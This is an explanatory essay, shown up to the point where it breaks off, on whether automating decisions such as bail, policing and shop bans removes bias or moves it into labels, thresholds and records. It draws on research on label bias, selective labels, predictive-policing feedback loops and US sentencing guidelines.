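# Does automating discretion remove bias, or move it into lists and labels?

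## The argument for automation and the steps of an automated decision

Courts, police forces and shops make many decisions about people they hardly know, such as whether to jail a defendant until trial, search a driver, or let a customer into the shop. Judges, officers and guards used to make these decisions by judgment. Software now does part of the work, for example by calculating a score from a defendant's record or checking a name or face against a stored list of people marked for special treatment. A decision is automated here if a fixed procedure carries out at least one step that used to depend on somebody's judgment. A person usually still acts on the result.

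The dispute over whether this makes decisions fairer turns mostly on four kinds of system.

Soon after an arrest, an American judge has to decide whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail. The decision should depend on the chance that the defendant will skip court or endanger the public, and pretrial risk tools estimate those chances from what happened to earlier defendants. A tool's builders pick a recorded outcome for it to predict, such as rearrest, and that outcome is called the label. One such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), turns age and criminal record into risk points by a fixed formula. In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) reported that more than 66 million people lived in places using the PSA, including all of Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah.

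A gang database is a police list of people who officers believe belong to a gang or associate with one. Officers look up a name to see whether it is listed, without any calculation of what the person is likely to do.

Watchlists are look-ups too. Some match names, as terrorism watchlists do, and others match faces. Face-matching software reduces a face to a string of numbers, compares it with the numbers for each stored picture and returns a measure of similarity. Police can run the comparison live on people walking past a camera, or later on a still from a crime scene.

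Shop-ban systems apply the same method to customers whom a retailer has recorded as thieves or troublemakers. Facewatch is the best-known supplier in Britain. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* that the company's system would soon alert police, as well as staff, about four seconds after a flagged shopper walked in. The supermarket chain Tesco plans to run facial recognition on recorded footage, according to *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the plan.

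### Discretion, disparity and bias

Discretion is a person's freedom to choose between outcomes when the rules do not settle the case. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives routine examples from Dutch government offices, such as whether an applicant is employable or whether parents count as unwilling to pay for their child's studies. Officials decide millions of such questions, and most attract no notice.

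A disparity is a difference between groups in outcomes or error rates, whatever its cause. Bias is a disparity that remains between people who are alike in the factors that should determine the decision. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Stinson (2022) describes supervising a university mathematics exam in the hall reserved for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of the roughly 80 students whose names began with Z were Asian. This was a large disparity in seating but not bias, because the hall had the same desks and light as the others, and surnames are as good a basis as any for a seating plan. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area also used alphabetical order to fill online classes, and ran short of teachers before they reached the end. Children whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late. This disparity was bias, because a surname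 should not determine when a child starts school.

Under the definition, a procedure can also be biased when it handles every record identically. Ludwig and Mullainathan ask the reader to imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and no arrests of white residents are. A formula that adds one point per past arrest would give the same score to a minority resident and a white resident with one arrest each. But half of the minority residents with one arrest did nothing, while all of the white residents with one arrest did what the police alleged. If the decision should depend on conduct, the formula is biased against minority residents.

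Whether a decision counts as biased therefore depends on what the people being compared must have in common. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, call this the reference qualification and insist that researchers state which one they use. They illustrate it with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma for internal transfers. Black and white workers with the same schooling had the same chance of a transfer. The Court still found discrimination, because the diploma had no bearing on ability to do the jobs and Black workers had had worse access to schooling. Comparing workers of equal ability therefore reveals a bias that comparing workers with equal schooling misses.

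### The case for automation

Laid out in premises, the argument for replacing judgment with a procedure runs like this:

1. Human judgment is biased and inconsistent.
2. A fixed procedure treats like cases alike.
3. People can inspect a procedure and correct it.
4. So automation reduces bias.

Premise 1 has plenty of support. Courts in New York City assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, yet research reviewed by Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Louisiana judges handed down sentences about 6 per cent longer after unexpected defeats of the state university's football team. One estimate in the same review attributes about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between Black and white defendants to racial discrimination. Bovens and Zouridis describe similar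 problems outside the courts. Dutch officials gave female students smaller grants than male students on the grounds that a girl could sew her own clothes, and a department head decided that a student who arrived by car could pay for his own education.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition, because the same age and record produce the same score whichever judge is sitting and whatever the football result. But this only provides consistency, and the city of false arrests shows how little consistency guarantees.

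The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) states best. The paper distinguishes the program that scores each person from the training program that used past data to produce it. Nobody can predict a complicated scoring program's behaviour by reading its code, but an investigator can change one feature of an applicant and run the program again, which is impossible with a hiring manager. The investigator can also check what outcome the builders chose and which data they used or left out, and so trace a disparity to one of those choices or to differences that already existed. Any overrides by officials are visible too.

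Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, supports this with two studies he worked on. To detect discrimination by employers, he and a colleague spent months faxing invented résumés and waiting for calls. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more calls. Finding the bias in a health-care program took only a statistical exercise. The program ranked patients by need, but its builders had used past spending to measure sickness, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. The researchers and the manufacturer each soon had a corrected prototype, but no such fix was available for hiring managers.

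The argument is good, but it depends on conditions, which its proponents state more frankly than many people who sell such systems. The builders must keep the training data and hand them over, and Mullainathan wrote in 2019 that the necessary regulation did not exist. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that "the Achilles' heel of all algorithms is the humans who build them." The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the bias is in the step the procedure replaces, or at least somewhere an inspector will look.

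### The rival argument

Critics deny that missing premise. People choose the records, the label and the cut-off that a formula uses, and they could be as biased in those choices as the judge whose discretion the formula was meant to limit. Discretion, and any bias in it, therefore moves from the step that the rules now constrain to one they do not. This is called displacement of discretion.

Bovens and Zouridis argued as early as 2002 that software designers were taking over the power of front-line clerks. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) concluded in *Automated Discretion* that designers' freedom had, if anything, grown since then, and that front-line staff who still entered data could influence the result through what they entered. They also report that other researchers disagree, arguing that front-line discretion does not move but becomes harder to see.

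In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green (2020) gives the fullest account of the discretion hidden in criminal justice risk assessments. Green locates it in the choices people make when they define risk, produce input data, set thresholds and respond to predictions.

Ludwig and Mullainathan would accept nearly all of that as description. They too blame the poor record of risk tools in American courts on human decisions about design and use, but they disagree with Green about the remedy. They think better builders and stricter buyers could fix the bad choices. Green thinks the harm comes from treating justice as a prediction problem, so a more accurate tool would entrench that harm. The legal scholar Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues against simply going back to judges, because a judge guessing at danger also extrapolates from an unequal past, only less visibly.

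### One defendant, step by step

The quarrel is easier to judge with a case in hand. Andre is an invented nineteen-year-old in an American city.

*An event enters the record.* Two officers find Andre in a park with a little marijuana and arrest him. He would have no record if they had warned him and walked on, or if their sergeant had sent them to a different park. People decide where to patrol, whom to stop and whether to arrest, and those decisions can affect racial groups unequally. Mayson cites evidence that Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, while police arrest Black people for it much more often.

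*Somebody makes an entry or a label.* The arrest goes into Andre's criminal history. It may also become a row, labelled "rearrested", in the data developers use to build a risk tool. The developers could have used convictions, or arrests for violence alone, as the label instead. Mayson points out that most tools described as predicting crime actually predict arrest. In 2017, American police made arrests for only 45.6 per cent of the violent offences and 17.6 per cent of the property offences they knew of. If arrests misstate one group's behaviour more than another's, the result is label bias.

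*The formula produces a score.* Two years later police arrest Andre again, over a stolen phone. The formula uses his age and record to give him a 4 out of 6. This step is mechanical, and it is the one people have in mind when they call the whole process mechanical, but people chose the inputs and weights earlier. In some tools the inputs include an interviewer's impressions. Green describes research in which staff played down risk factors for minority defendants accused of minor offences and interpreted the evidence on violent offenders to reach a high score.

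*A threshold turns the score into a recommendation.* The threshold is the score above which a system raises an alert or recommends action. Suppose Andre's county recommends detention for anything above 3. Officials choose that number by weighing jail against crime, because statistics alone can't determine the right one. Across the tools Green surveys, the top risk category can correspond to a rearrest rate as low as 3.8 per cent. Officials can also change when a tool recommends detention. After several people released on gun charges in New Jersey were arrested again, the state Attorney General's office pressed the courts to have the tool recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their score. In 2017, the US immigration enforcement agency went further and altered its tool to recommend detention in every case.

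*A person acts on the recommendation or overrides it.* An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Andre's judge can release him anyway. The tool that Ludwig and Mullainathan helped to build for New York City recommended release for 83.9 per cent of Black defendants and 83.5 per cent of white ones. After judges acted on those recommendations, white defendants had a 3-point advantage. This disparity does not prove bias, since the judges may have known things the tool did not.

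*The outcome becomes a new record.* The judge keeps Andre in jail. Detention before trial makes a defendant more likely to plead guilty, according to research Green cites, and a conviction will raise Andre's score next time. Nobody can find out whether this score was right, because Andre can't be rearrested on the street while he is in jail. This is the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is visible only for people who were treated in a certain way, here those whom judges released.

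Each step in this chain is upstream of the steps after it and downstream of the steps before it. Andre's path suggests that premise 3 holds much better for some upstream choices than for others. Developers and officials choose the label, the weights and the threshold once for everybody, usually in a document that an auditor can ask for. But officers decide whom to arrest many thousands of times a year, and there is no record of the teenagers they let go to compare with Andre's.

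### Why a look-up is different

Suppose Andre goes to a supermarket instead. A guard reports him for theft, the company adds his picture to its register, and a month later a camera at another branch finds a face similar enough to his to pass the threshold. Staff get an alert and make him leave. The steps are much the same, but no one has trained a model on past outcomes to forecast what he will do, so there is no trained label and there can be no label bias. Any bias in the system must lie in the entry (whom guards watch and report), the match, the threshold or the response.

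Face-matching software learns from large collections of pictures, and as a result may be worse at telling some groups' faces apart. For the person at the shop door, that error appears in the match, where a tester can measure it.

Two British incidents show why it matters which step goes wrong. Both come from SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog that retells press coverage and so should be used with care. Staff at a London Sainsbury's ejected Warren Rajah after an alert about somebody else. The retailer said that the technology had worked and that staff had approached the wrong man. A B&M branch in Cardiff barred Byron Long for allegedly stealing £75 of goods on a visit when he had paid for a packet of cat treats. The error was in the staff's response to the alert in Rajah's case and in the watchlist entry in Long's, so testing the accuracy of the face-matching software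 would have caught neither.

Look-ups are also harder to prove wrong than predictions. A false positive is a person flagged by the system who is not what the flag says. For a pretrial tool, researchers can at least count the released defendants with high scores who stayed out of trouble. But no later event, not even ten years without trouble, shows that a man listed in a gang database was never in a gang.

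### What the evidence could show

Suppose that among defendants who pose the same risk, judges working alone detain Black defendants at a rate ten percentage points higher than they detain white defendants. A county then introduces a risk score. If the gap in who is jailed falls to zero, automation has removed the bias. If both groups get the same scores but the gap is still ten points, because arrests or overrides now cause the disparity that judges' guesses used to cause, the bias has moved. Several scholars say something similar happened when American sentencing rules shifted power from judges to prosecutors. If the gap falls to four points, and those four come from policing or overrides, automation has removed part of the bias and moved the rest. The gap could also widen if the score relies on biased records.

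To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to measure the whole process before and after automation, because a score can look fair in isolation whichever outcome occurred. They also need to know which defendants posed the same risk. They usually judge that from arrest records, which come from the earlier step suspected of bias.

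## Mathematical models of what biased records teach an algorithm

In a mathematical model, the researcher specifies how people behave instead of inferring it from suspect records. The researcher can then add a biased official, work out what records that official would leave, and calculate what a program would learn from them. The results are exact, but only as good as the assumptions. Some of them show that a program trained on biased decisions need not copy the bias, contrary to common belief.

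### Officers who search one group too readily

The economists Rambachan and Roth (2020) examined that belief in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*. Their running example is police officers who search pedestrians for contraband. An officer estimates the chance that a pedestrian is carrying contraband using information that ends up in the data, such as age, sex, place and time, and information that doesn't, such as how the person behaved.

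An officer gains 1 from finding contraband and loses *c* on every search. An unbiased officer therefore searches when the chance of a find is at least *c*. A biased officer gets an extra payoff, τ (tau), from searching members of one group, and so searches them when the chance is at least *c* − τ. A larger τ means more bias, which can be dislike of the group or a mistaken view of it.

An analyst then trains a program on the records. The analyst knows each person's group and recorded features but not the behaviour the officer saw, and knows what a person was carrying only if an officer searched them. Rambachan and Roth find that the best possible program's predictions, and how they change as τ grows, depend on which label it is trained to predict.

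Suppose two groups of pedestrians, A and B, each contain 100 people. In each group, 50 people look nervous, and 15 of them (30 per cent) carry contraband. The other 50 look calm, and 5 of them (10 per cent) carry it. The data do not record who looked nervous. Officers search members of group A only if the chance of a find is at least *c*, here 25 per cent, so they search only the nervous ones. Their bias against group B lowers the threshold by 20 percentage points, to 5 per cent, so they search everyone in that group.

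| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People carrying contraband | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Label: finds among people searched | 15 of 50 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Label: search | 50 of 100 (50%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Label: searched and found, with zero for everyone else | 15 of 100 (15%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Suppose the analyst trains the program on finds among the people searched, and it predicts 30 per cent for group A and 20 per cent for group B. If police then searched everyone whose predicted rate was at least 25 per cent, they would search all of group A and none of group B. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that as officers' bias against a group grows, the predicted rate for that group usually falls and never rises, while the rate for the other group stays the same. Officers search the most suspicious people first, so lowering the bar adds people who are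 less likely to be carrying anything than those already in the data, which reduces the average. If the officers had been unbiased, the program would have predicted 30 per cent for both groups.

In this example, the program scores group B correctly but misjudges group A, because group A's calm members are missing from the data. The reversal therefore shows only that the officers' bias now favours the people they targeted, not that the program is fair.

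The analyst could instead use the search decision as the label, so that the program predicts whom an officer would search. Group B then scores 100 per cent and group A 50 per cent. With this label, the disfavoured group's score provably never falls as bias grows, because a lower bar for searching its members means more of them are searched. According to Rambachan and Roth, developers of hiring software often use the human decision as the label too.

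The remaining option is to keep everybody in the data and enter a zero for anyone the officers did not search, as if a search had found nothing. Some medical prediction models do this. Group B scores 20 per cent and group A 15, because the five calm carriers in group A are recorded as zeros. Here too, bias can only raise the disfavoured group's score, since extra searches can add finds but never remove them.

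When the label is finds among the people searched, the officers' bias affects only who is in the data. With either of the other labels, it affects what the program is trained to predict. A gang database or a shop's register of banned customers involves no training, but it most resembles the search label, because each entry records an officer's or guard's decision about a person.

### What the reversal depends on

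The reversal needs officers who see something that the data lack. If the records did say who looked nervous, the program would compare nervous people with nervous people and predict 30 per cent for both groups. (It would have nothing to go on for the calm members of group A.)

The reversal also depends on honest records of what the searches found. Suppose officers plant evidence on one in eight of the 80 members of group B who carry nothing. The find rate in group B goes up to 30 per cent and the reversal disappears. If they plant it on one in five, the rate is 36 per cent and the program is biased against group B. Officers could also remove the reversal by ignoring a third of the contraband they found in group A, which would give both groups a rate of 20 per cent.

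The program must also be able to tell the groups apart. In the example, a program without access to group membership would pool the 35 finds from 150 searches and estimate a 23 per cent chance of a find for everyone. In real data, other features such as address often reveal race. Rambachan and Roth show that the reversal still occurs if these features reveal race perfectly, but that if they reveal it only partly, the gap between the groups can move in either direction.

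The theorems still hold if officers make random errors in judging risk, provided the errors are unrelated to what people are carrying and have a suitably regular distribution. Rambachan and Roth leave open what happens if officers act on stereotypes or judge one group less accurately than the other.

Another test of the model used data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which covered more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. The test treated the officer's stated reason for a stop as the information the analyst lacks, then discarded searches under a rule that grew steadily harsher on Black pedestrians. As the simulated bias grew, a program trained on finds among the remaining searches put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while programs trained on the other two labels put more of them there. Since the simulated officers follow the model's own threshold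 rule, the test confirms that the mechanism works with realistic data but is weak evidence about how real officers choose.

The reversal still occurs when bias also reduces the number of records for the disfavoured group. A manager who demands more of Black applicants hires only the unusually promising ones. The Black employees in the data therefore outperform white employees with the same recorded qualifications, and a program trained on job performance favours Black applicants. Similarly, a judge who releases Black defendants only when they seem especially safe would lower the risk scores that a pretrial tool gives Black defendants. But a pretrial tool learns from rearrests, and if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, that raises their scores. The model can't be used to tell which effect is larger, because it leaves out the second.

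### Outcomes that nobody sees

The missing search results in this model are a case of the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease from electrocardiograms, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians already knew of a similar problem, verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who look ill, a cheaper test's accuracy among those patients is a poor estimate of its accuracy among other patients.

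The problem affects testing as much as training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the usual benchmark measures a model's error only on people whom earlier decisions let through, since a bank, for example, doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers the harder case where a judge acts on information missing from the data, so a statistician can calculate only a range for how accurate and fair a program would be. Getting a single answer requires assuming that every kind of defendant had some chance of release and that, among defendants with the same recorded features, the judge's choice was unrelated to the outcome. The second assumption rules out the kind of private information that produces bias reversal.

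A fairness check can therefore miss a disparity. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that zero disparity among people whose outcomes are known does not imply zero disparity overall. One common test compares the share of creditworthy people in each group who get a loan. If the lender runs the test only on people who got loans, that share is 100 per cent for both groups, however many creditworthy applicants it rejected.

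The lender could fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but the errors in those predictions then distort the comparison. For the gap between two groups in the ability to repay, Valdrighi and colleagues derive the formula

measured gap = true gap + *r*₁ε₁ − *r*₀ε₀

where *r* is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is the average error in the predictions about those rejected people. Say the lender rejects 60 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 0, and the predictions understate repayment by 10 percentage points in both. The errors are the same size, but the measured gap is still wrong by 4 points, to the disadvantage of group 1.

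### Label bias

Label bias arises when recorded outcomes are wrong, whereas the selective labels problem arises when outcomes are missing. Let Y be the outcome the decision is about, such as whether a person commits a crime, and let Y′ be the record used in its place, such as an arrest. The label is biased between two groups if people with the same Y have different chances of a given Y′ depending on their group.

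Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, express this as a flip rate, the share of a disadvantaged group's true positives that the data list as negatives:

*f* = Pr(Y′ = negative | Y = positive, disadvantaged group)

A similar calculation applies to the "searched and found" label in the pedestrian example. The label marks 5 of the 20 carriers in group A as non-carriers, a flip rate of 25 per cent, and none of the 20 carriers in group B. It is biased even though the officers recorded every search honestly.

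Ceccon and colleagues altered the training data in seven datasets, including data on credit, recidivism and chest X-rays. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, flipped their labels, or changed how strongly other features indicated group membership, then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than earlier research had suggested. Flipped labels combined with features that revealed group membership did much more harm. The unaltered data may also have been biased, however, since the recidivism labels come from the justice system.

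Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, explain the role of revealing features with a formula. They measure a model's bias by changing an application so that the applicant appears male or female, and comparing the two scores. If a biased label adds a certain amount to men's scores on average and a different amount to women's, then

bias of the model = bias it would have with a correct label + (men's average addition − women's average addition) × *d*

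where *d* is how far the change of apparent sex shifts the estimated probability that the applicant is male. With no trace of sex in the data, *d* is zero and the model inherits nothing.

Isley and colleagues tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, treating the admissions officers' scores as correct and then adding bias themselves. They left sex out of the model's inputs, but it could be predicted almost perfectly from the standard numerical encoding of the application text, and *d* came to 0.91. A label that added one point to men's scores and took one from women's would therefore shift the model's scores by about 1.8 points in men's favour. Before they added any bias, the model already had a small one of about 0.64 points against men. They suspect that the encoding missed some relevant qualities that differ between men and women, so the model used signs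 of sex as a substitute. When they replaced the encoding with hundreds of items written by experts, such as coursework and work experience, the models selected stronger classes with smaller disparities between the sexes.

In lending simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), imposing a fairness rule on the finished model mostly failed to correct for a biased label, because rules such as equal error rates define errors using that same label. Requiring the lender to approve equal shares of both groups worked only when the label was wrong by a constant amount for one group.

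The same difficulty affects the claim that fairness rules endanger the public by making predictions of reoffending less accurate. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They argue that critics of fairness rules measure accuracy against biased rearrest data, and that a model that is worse at predicting rearrest might be better at predicting crime. This is a sound objection, but they also say that reliable figures on who commits crimes don't exist, which makes the critics' claim as hard to disprove as to prove.

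### When more information makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that giving a model more data can make its predictions worse when the label is biased. Developers often include all the data they have, expecting useful information to improve the predictions and the rest to have little effect.

Suppose two men were each arrested once in the past year, and the average resident of each man's neighbourhood commits four offences a year. Police make an arrest for half of offences in the first man's neighbourhood and a tenth in the second's, so one arrest suggests about two offences by the first man and about ten by the second. If each man's offending next year falls halfway between his own past and the average, the first will commit three offences and the second seven, but the first can expect 1.5 arrests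 and the second 0.7. A model that uses neighbourhood data will correctly predict more arrests for the first man, and anyone who reads that prediction as a forecast of crime will wrongly conclude that he will commit more offences. Without neighbourhood data, the model would give both men the same score, which is closer to the truth about their offending.

The theorem compares a simple score, which predicts the record Y′ from some features X, with a complex score that also uses an extra feature Z. The question is which of them comes closer to the true outcome Y. Measured by average squared error,

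error of complex score − error of simple score = V − 2C

V is the variation in the record that Z explains among people with the same X, and it can't be negative. C is the average covariance between the complex score and the true outcome among people with the same X. If C is zero or negative, the extra feature can't help, and it does harm if it changes the score at all. If C is positive, the feature is worth including only if C exceeds half of V. A single feature that enters the score linearly should be left out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes up with the record and down with the true outcome, or the reverse.

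This requires systematic error in the record. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove in the paper's 2023 preprint that extra information can't make the score worse if the record differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on two data sets. The first covered 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. Nobody knows which of these people went on to commit crimes, so the researchers simulated future offending under a range of assumptions about how it varied with the amount of policing where the arrest took place. Leaving out the arrest location gave better predictions of crime if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record. Including it gave better predictions if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The simulations can't establish which assumption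 is right.

The second data set came from the health-care program that used spending as a measure of sickness. A model with 128 predictors, which left out past spending and demographic details, found more of the very sick patients than a model with all 150, and it enrolled more Black patients however many places the program had. This is better evidence than the arrest example because the data included later illness, a measure of the true outcome, although they were a synthetic copy of the originals, made to protect patients' privacy.

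This result is a problem for anyone hoping to find bias by inspecting a program. An analyst can calculate how neighbourhood relates to arrest, but to decide whether to include neighbourhood, they also need to know how it relates to crime, and they can't learn that from the arrest records.

### Feedback loops

In the models so far, the records don't change while the program learns from them. But when police use a program to decide where to patrol, its predictions affect which crimes they discover and record next.

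Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls. A town has one patrol officer and two districts, A and B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and goes to A if it was red or B if it was black. If the officer discovers a crime that day, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Ideally, each district's share of the patrols would come to match its share of the crime.

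When the model learns only from these discoveries, that doesn't happen. If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. Suppose the urn starts with 609 red and 379 black balls, the numbers of past incidents in two parts of Oakland. District A would then receive about 62 per cent of patrols on average, however long the process runs, even though the crime rates are equal. If the crime rates differ at all, the result is more extreme. With a rate of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, every patrol eventually goes to B.

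Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because the police learn of them wherever officers are patrolling. Suppose reported and discovered crimes count equally and both reflect the true crime rates. Under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, district A, with a crime rate of 10 per cent, then receives 46.4 per cent of patrols, when its fair share is 47.6. But if B's rate is 20 per cent, A receives 26.8 per cent instead of 33.3. The loop does little harm when the districts have similar crime rates, but that is also when there is least reason to use the program.

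The loop disappears if the analyst discards discovered crimes in proportion to patrol time. If the officer spends nine days in ten in district A, the analyst discards nine in ten of the crimes discovered there and one in ten of those discovered in B. In simulations by Ensign and colleagues, the urn then settled on each district's true share of crime. The same filter largely corrected PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes rather like earthquakes with aftershocks, without changing the program.

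However, the correction assumes that reports and discoveries reflect true crime rates. If residents of some districts seldom call the police, the reports are biased too. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation of Bogotá in which models trained only on victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where people reported less.

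Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, for suitably well-behaved models, this kind of retraining settles down if εβ/γ is less than 1. ε is how much the population changes when the model changes, β is how sharply the model's measure of error responds to changes in the data, and γ is how strongly that measure favours one best model over its neighbours. So retraining settles when the model has only a mild effect on the world. But a settled model can still be wrong, as when an urn model settles on sending every patrol to one district.

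The proof also assumes that the analyst sees everybody's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example in which this assumption fails. A lender's applicants would all repay, and it scores them using a model with a single weight. Increasing the weight lowers the scores of 90 per cent of applicants and raises those of the other 10 per cent. With complete data, the best weight is zero and everybody gets a loan. But if the lender starts with any weight above zero, it accepts only the 10 per cent, sees that all of them repay, and on retraining raises the weight as far as it will go. The other 90 per cent never get a loan, so the lender never learns that they would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the lender assume nearly the worst about the outcomes it can't see, which keeps the error within a limit. Rules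 that renew a gang-database entry after each new contact with police could produce a similar loop, since officers have more reason to stop people who are already listed.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore using the city's crime records. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers wherever recent crime is densest, under eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and reporting. With PredPol, patrols became less evenly spread between neighbourhoods in all eight. The same happened with hot-spot policing in six of the eight when it used a month of data, and in three when it used a year. PredPol was still fairer on average over the 300 days by most of the measures they used.

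The direction of the bias also varied. Training the program on aggravated assaults alone shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, while training it on all crimes mostly shifted them towards white ones. Sometimes the gap between Black and white neighbourhoods shrank for a while as patrols moved from one to the other, but Semsar and colleagues expect that it would later have grown again. Their simulation treats recorded crime as all the crime there was, applies one reporting rate to the whole city and ignores any deterrent effect of patrols, so its figures are more useful for understanding how the methods behave than for describing Baltimore.

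Neither method in the simulation involves an officer's own judgment. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, which Semsar and colleagues also describe, comes closer to a comparison with people. Human analysts chose the places to patrol on some days, and an algorithm chose them on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two, but the trial did not test where patrols would go after long use of the algorithm.

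## What happened when sentencing rules limited judges' discretion

American courts replaced judgment with a fixed procedure long before pretrial risk scores became common. Until the 1980s, a federal judge could usually choose any sentence within a wide legal range, such as zero to twenty years. In 1984 Congress, citing studies that had found racial and other disparities in sentencing, created the US Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines, which took effect in 1987. Under the guidelines, the judge starts from the offence, adjusts for facts such as the quantity of drugs, and arrives at an offence level on a 43-level scale. A grid combines that level with the defendant's criminal history to give a narrow range, such as 8 to 14 months. Judges could depart from the range only for specified reasons. Congress also passed more mandatory minimums, laws that set the lowest sentence for a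 crime.

Critics predicted that discretion would move to prosecutors and that racial disparity would move with it. Vance and Oleson (2014), in *Displaced Discretion*, quote an early critic who compared the justice system to hydraulic brakes, in which fluid pushed down at one point bulges out at another. The "hydraulic" theory is an older name for this displacement of discretion. There is strong evidence that prosecutors gained power over sentences, but mixed evidence that disparity moved to them.

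### Whoever picks the charge picks the sentence

Suppose police find a gun in the car that took a man to a burglary. The prosecutor can charge him with burglary alone or add a charge of carrying a firearm during a violent crime. A conviction on the added charge means at least five more years on top of the burglary sentence, and the judge normally can't take them off. Prosecutors leave the gun out often enough that the practice has a name, "swallowing the gun". In *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, Starr and Rehavi (2013) retell a former US attorney's story about an assistant prosecutor who wanted to drop a gun charge against a drug dealer because the dealer was a farm boy and his gun was a rifle.

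The guidelines' designers anticipated this and told judges to count conduct that the prosecutor had not charged. But over 95 per cent of federal convictions come from guilty pleas, and plea agreements usually include an agreed version of the facts. In a 1996 survey, only 8 per cent of judges said they looked behind those agreements "somewhat or very frequently". About three-quarters of the district judges and chief probation officers surveyed that year said prosecutors had the most influence on the final sentence.

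The guidelines increased prosecutors' power without increasing their discretion. Starr and Rehavi point out that prosecutors already had almost unlimited freedom to choose charges, but under the guidelines those choices determined more of the sentence.

### Why controlling for the recommended sentence hides bias

Most studies of sentencing compare defendants whose recommended sentences were the same. If two men each drive to a burglary with a gun in the car, the prosecutor might charge one only with burglary, for which the guidelines recommend, say, 24 months, and add a gun charge for the other, bringing his total to 84 months. If the judge gives both men the recommended sentence, a study that controls for the recommendation will find no disparity, although one man serves five years longer for the same conduct. The study would still find none if prosecutors added the gun charge only for Black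 defendants.

Controlling for the recommendation can also make judges look more biased than they are. The Commission reported that between December 2007 and September 2011 Black men received sentences 19.5 per cent longer than white men, after controls that included the recommended sentence. Starr and Rehavi show that this figure is compatible with very different total disparities. If prosecutors had been harsher on white defendants and raised their recommended sentences by 19.5 per cent for the same conduct, judges would have cancelled that disparity. If prosecutors had instead raised Black defendants' recommended sentences by 30 per cent, the total gap would have been about 55 per cent (1.30 × 1.195).

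The recommended sentence is therefore a result of the process under study, and a researcher who holds it constant removes from the measured disparity any bias that went into it. *Federal Criminal Sentencing* (2023) suggests how much of a disparity such controls can account for. Black defendants' federal sentences were about 19 months longer on average, and demographic factors and elements of the guidelines accounted for nearly 17 of those months. The paper treats the 17 months as a sign of the system's unequal impact, not as proof that the system was fair.

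Studies that include only people who reached sentencing can also miss bias. If it takes a less serious case to convict a Black defendant than a white one, the Black defendants in the data will have done less, on average, than white defendants who look the same on paper. Equal sentences would then punish the Black defendants more harshly for what they did.

### Minnesota and the District of Columbia

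Minnesota's 1980 guidelines bound judges tightly but did not regulate prosecutors at all, so the state should have been a good place to find discretion and bias moving from judges to prosecutors. *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing* (Miethe, 1987) compared 1,273 felons convicted in eight counties before the guidelines with 1,369 from the first eighteen months under them and 1,738 from the following year. If discretion and bias had moved to prosecutors, a defendant's race, sex, marital status and employment should have become better predictors of charges and plea deals.

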